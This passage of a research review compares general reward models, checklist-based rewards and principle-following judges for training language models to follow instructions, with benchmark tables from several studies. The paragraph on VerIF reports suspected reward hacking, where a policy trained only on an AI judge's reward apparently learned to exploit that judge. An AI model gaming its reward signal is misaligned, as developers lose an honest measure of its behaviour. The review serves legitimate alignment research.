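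Much better scores didn't help when the reward model and the policy were mismatched. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, also gave the best result of the 17 in best-of-N sampling, but training with it left the policy at 54.5, almost where it began. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but different later training. Malik and colleagues saw the same gap with a weaker drift penalty. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using the released one, which is a problem for anyone who wants an off-the-shelf reward model.

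These results measure general ability, not how well models follow stated criteria. The reward model that scored 49.8 appears to have got 31% of the Precise IF items right, within the range expected from guessing. The column headings in that appendix seem to be out of order, but the main results show which column is Precise IF. This reward model could hardly have trained the policy to follow precise constraints, so the gain to 60.2 probably had another cause. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any late decline like the one in the three-way example above.

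### Rewards built from the criteria themselves

A more direct test is to replace the general reward model with one that checks the stated criteria, keep the rest of the training the same, and see whether the policy follows instructions better. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes such a comparison. It works as follows:

1. Small models answer each of 130,000 real user requests, and Qwen2.5-72B turns the ways these answers could fail into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each with a weight.
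2. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each request.
3. Qwen2.5-72B rates each response on each checklist item from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 such ratings. Where a program can check the item exactly, its verdict counts for half.
4. The response with the higher weighted average becomes the chosen one. Only the 40% of pairs that differ most on some item go into DPO training.

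The baselines used the same requests, but another scorer chose between the responses. The table gives the policy's results. IFEval, FollowBench and InFoBench test whether responses meet constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general appeal by comparing responses with GPT-4's.

| Scorer used in training | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
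| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 76.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and programs, with a checklist | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Both reward models made the policy slightly worse on IFEval and FollowBench, but better on InFoBench. Skywork's largest gain was on AlpacaEval, where it beat the checklist by almost 9 points. A general reward model can therefore make responses more appealing but slightly less likely to meet exact constraints.

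Some of this could come from the kind of mismatch Malik and colleagues found, because Skywork was built on Gemma and ArmoRM on Llama, while the policy was a Qwen model. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the judge without a checklist was the same Qwen model that graded the checklists, and training with it also lowered all three constraint scores.

Individual scores show what may have gone wrong. One user asked for a sentence with the word "dense". Two responses used the word correctly, but Skywork gave one 33.1 and the other 8.0, so training would have pushed the policy towards the first for reasons unrelated to the request. Another user asked for a Spanish translation. Without a checklist, the judge gave full marks to both a correct translation and a garbled string in several scripts. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0.

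The gains from checklists are modest. On the strictest IFEval measure, which requires a response to meet every constraint exactly as written, the checklist policy scored 72.6, up from 72.5 before training, while the policy trained with Skywork scored 68.0. The results also depended on how the checklists were written. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote them from the request alone, without looking at possible failures, the policy scored 72.8 on FollowBench instead of 75.3. When training started from the Qwen model without instruction tuning, the checklist policy scored 51.7 on FollowBench, below the 55.8 from ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations.

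The comparison also weakens the case for using Chat Hard scores to guide training. Training with the checklist scorer produced the better instruction follower, even though the scorer did worse than Skywork on Chat Hard (80.7% against 89.9%). It also did much worse on RewardBench's Safety section (71.4% against 93.0%), and the researchers say their method is no substitute for safety training.

The gains were much larger when the reward was used directly in reinforcement learning. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) split the constraints in about 22,000 instructions into two groups. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B judged the rest, such as style. GRPO then trained the policy, using the average of the two verdicts as the reward. This training raised Tulu 3 SFT's strict IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5%, while its maths and general knowledge results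 stayed about the same or improved. The released Tulu 3 model, trained from the same starting point with about 271,000 preference pairs and a reward for checkable constraints, scored 79.7% on IFEval.

Peng and colleagues also removed parts of the reward. The table gives the share of responses that met every constraint. Multi-IF scores are for the third turn of a conversation. CFBench covers many kinds of constraint.

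| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tulu 3 SFT) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Programs and Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

The third row is the most relevant to AI judges. Using QwQ-32B alone to check everything raised IFEval by 13 points, even though on a separate test it picked the better of two responses to an instruction only 37% of the time. Ties probably explain why that figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. The judge gives each response a 0 or a 1, so two responses often receive the same score, and a tie apparently doesn't count as correct. A tied pair doesn't favor either response during training, so a judge can score below 50% on such a test and still train a policy well.

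Reward hacking may also have occurred. When the judge was the only source of reward, the reward rose faster during training than with programs alone, but the final policy was worse than with the judge and programs together. Peng and colleagues suggest that a policy can fit or exploit a judge more easily than a program. They didn't train with a general reward model, the usual alternative, so their results support checking criteria directly but don't show how much worse that model would have done.

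### Two readings of the low scores

One reading of the benchmark scores is that general reward models are unsuitable for training on stated criteria. A scorer that pushes a policy toward the criteria only 13% as strongly as a perfect scorer would will mostly reward other things. The policy then learns those other things, as the AlpacaEval gains with Skywork suggest. The errors are also systematic, so more data doesn't average them out.

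The opposite reading is that moderate accuracy is enough for training. LLMBar and IF-RewardBench contain unusually hard comparisons, and an ordinary pair of samples is often easier to judge. On this view, even a weak average preference for responses that meet the criteria helps, provided that training runs long enough and the policy doesn't learn to produce violations that score well. The nine similar PPO results support this view, as does the progress made in training with QwQ-32B as the only judge.

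The two kinds of evidence mostly concern different goals. The PPO experiments show that moderate accuracy is enough to improve a model's average over many tasks. The checklist study is the most direct evidence on meeting constraints, and in it, training with two highly rated reward models slightly lowered the policy's scores on two of three tests. This favours the more pessimistic reading for exact constraints, but it is one study of a 7B policy, the changes were only one or two points, and scores on InFoBench improved.

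QwQ-32B's results show that an imperfect judge can be good enough when it has a specific question to answer. They aren't evidence that general reward models are good enough, because QwQ received the list of constraints and had to check them.

### When the principle is not in the request

Some developers want to train on a written principle that users never see, such as "prefer short answers" or "admit uncertainty". LLMBar, Chat Hard and Precise IF don't test whether a scorer follows such a principle. A scorer could do well on them by judging how well a response serves the user, and still ignore a separate rule that requires something else. IF-RewardBench comes closer because it includes cases where the system prompt conflicts with the user. Of the 16 scorers that Wen and colleagues list for those cases, only GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash ranked more pairs correctly than incorrectly.

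RABench does supply the principle separately. Yu and colleagues wrote 50 principles for it, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, and combined them with prompts from RewardBench. Ten language models, instructed to follow the principle, answered each prompt. Four AI judges ranked the answers, an algorithm kept the orderings that most judges supported, and two people checked every ranking. This produced 1,002 rankings, equivalent to about 31,800 pairwise comparisons.

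| Scorer | Type | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted judge, helped set the labels | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything-8B | judge trained to follow principles | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | prompted judge, helped set the labels | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge, helped set the labels | 72.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | classifier | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | prompted judge | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything-8B, without principles | judge trained on the same data | 67.4 |
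| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | classifier | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | classifier | 63.0 |

The version of RewardAnything without principles never saw a principle, in training or in the test, and still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly. Answers that are better in general evidently also tend to follow the principle better, perhaps because stronger models are better at both. The three classifiers scored between 63% and 71%, so they may not have used the principle at all. A scorer at 70% on RABench could give a policy a training signal that looks useful, but most of that signal might reward generally good answers rather than following the principle.

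A stricter test would keep the responses fixed and reverse the principle. A scorer that ignored the principle would rank each pair the same way both times, so it would be right once per pair and average 50%.

The wording of a principle also affects the score. Yu and colleagues tested several versions with RewardAnything on RM-Bench's hard level, where the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is polished. A principle of judging only accuracy gave 82.5%, and one that put accuracy ahead of length gave 81.6%. The score dropped when the principle treated length and correctness as equally important. Listing "accurate and detailed" as goals without ranking them worked worse than the vague "Good responses are preferred", and the best version specified which goal takes priority when they conflict. A low score may therefore come from an ambiguous principle as well as from a weak judge.

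Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on a separate principle, using GRPO with 2,000 prompts and RewardAnything as the only reward. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently and offer alternatives, without refusing safe requests. After training, the policy refused slightly fewer safe requests, and more of its necessary refusals were helpful. It did better on both measures than a policy trained the same way with a Skywork reward model.

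Ordinary preference data did little to train the Skywork model to favour that style of refusal, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of stating a preference than of RewardAnything's accuracy in applying it. GPT-4.1, one of the four judges behind RewardAnything's training labels, also judged the general quality of the two policies' answers. The experiment covers one broad principle about tone and safety, and a principle that required something exact, or something users dislike, would be a harder test.
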